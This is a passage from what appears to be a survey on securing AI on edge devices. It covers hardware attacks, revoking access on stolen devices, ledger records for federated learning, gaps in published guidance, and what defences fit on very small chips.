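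Kiri and colleagues excluded physical attacks, such as measuring the chip's power use or disturbing its voltage to cause errors. Huckelberry and colleagues note that TrustZone, the protected mode on many ARM chips, does not encrypt its memory, so an attacker who taps the connections can read it. The smallest ARM chips lack TrustZone. Hiding secrets from power measurements can take more than seven times as much computation and eleven times as much memory.

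However, the danger may be smaller than laboratory attacks suggest. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the large Android study found that methods for extracting models from memory or physical signals often failed on real apps. Protected hardware cannot stop a deceptive image from fooling a model that is working as intended.

### Lost and stolen devices

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends being able to wipe a lost device remotely and cancel its access immediately. If the hardware allows it, the owner can make the stored model and data unreadable by destroying the encryption key instead of erasing the whole disk. Cancelling access works well only if each device has its own credentials. If ten hospitals share one credential, the vendor cannot cancel it for a stolen computer without replacing it at the other nine.

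A thief can prevent a remote wipe by keeping the device offline. Microsoft acknowledges that disconnected devices cannot rely on live revocation and need to enforce their own rules. One option is a key that expires after seven days unless the device passes attestation again. A thief who sent 50 queries a second could still make about 30 million in that time, so a protected query limit would help too. A shorter expiry period would reduce that number, but a hospital that lost its connection would lose the use of its model sooner. Expiry also requires a clock that the thief cannot set back, and it does not protect a model the thief has already copied.

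### Distributed ledgers

Sen and Dasgupta suggest recording model updates, attestation results and configuration changes in a distributed ledger, a record that several parties keep copies of and extend by agreement. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Ten hospitals could then agree on which model they used in each round, even if one of them later changed its own copy.

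A ledger could also expose a hospital that sends different models to different neighbours. If every hospital must record a fingerprint of the model it sends, a neighbour that receives a different model will notice. This check would not work with privacy schemes that deliberately send each neighbour a different noisy copy, and it would not reveal a poisoned model that the attacker sends to everyone.

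Ledgers do not make updates private, and Wingarz and colleagues note that ledger-based designs still use differential privacy and secure aggregation to do so. Reaching agreement on a ledger also takes time and computing power. Sen and Dasgupta warn that this can conflict with real-time use, and that lighter ledgers run by a fixed group are less decentralised. A few seconds' delay would matter little in a training round that lasts most of a minute, but a car cannot wait that long to combine its sensor readings. An attacker who can jam a hospital's connection can also delay its ledger entries.

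### How the guidance matches the three classes of attack

The two guidance documents deal best with attacks on the device and its interfaces.

| Attack | Relevant recommendations | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or blocked messages | Protections that work offline; alerts for unusual connection problems | How long a training round should wait, and how much weight late updates should get |
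| False clocks | Tests with false sensor data; shut-offs that do not depend on the AI | How to protect the clock itself |
| Corrupted training updates | Signed models; records of how somebody built them | How to combine updates from participants who may be dishonest |
| Membership inference | Collecting less data; protecting it from other software | How much a model or its updates reveal about one person |
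| Misuse of an interface | Separate, limited credentials; limits on requests; monitoring | Which query limit would prevent copying |

The Canadian guidelines do not explicitly mention membership inference, clock attacks or rollback to an old version. Microsoft's guidance does not discuss membership inference or clocks either. Encrypting a hospital's stored X-rays does not help if an attacker can learn about a patient from the model's answers.

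Surveys cover more of these attacks, including those on training. Sen and Dasgupta recommend robust aggregation, differential privacy, secure boot and attestation, but they did not test these on small devices. They describe a traffic system in Hangzhou that uses secure boot and encrypted connections, and treat reported improvements in congestion as evidence for trusted edge AI, but these improvements do not show that the security measures stopped an attack. Wingarz and colleagues are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether many edge devices would have the resources to run participant-side defences.

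### What fits on a very small device

Huckelberry and colleagues found about 347 publications from 2015 to 2023 on running machine learning on very small devices, and only nine on security. They judged many defences by code size, without running them alongside a model. Secure boot did well because it is already common on these chips and adds little work.

Signed updates also seem small enough for these devices. The software takes about 55 kilobytes of storage, including the network code. On one board with a megabyte of storage, a model that recognises spoken keywords leaves 312 kilobytes free, and signed updates would use about 18 per cent of that space. A common library for encrypted internet connections takes between 45 and 300 kilobytes, so the largest version would fill almost all of it. The standard format for signed manifests on small devices was still a draft in June 2026, according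 to Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*.

Sen and Dasgupta suggest leaving the heavier work to a nearby gateway, a larger computer that connects the sensors to the network. The gateway could keep detailed logs and look for unusual readings from its sensors. But each sensor would still have to check its own software when it starts, because an attacker who replaced that software could make the sensor ignore the gateway.
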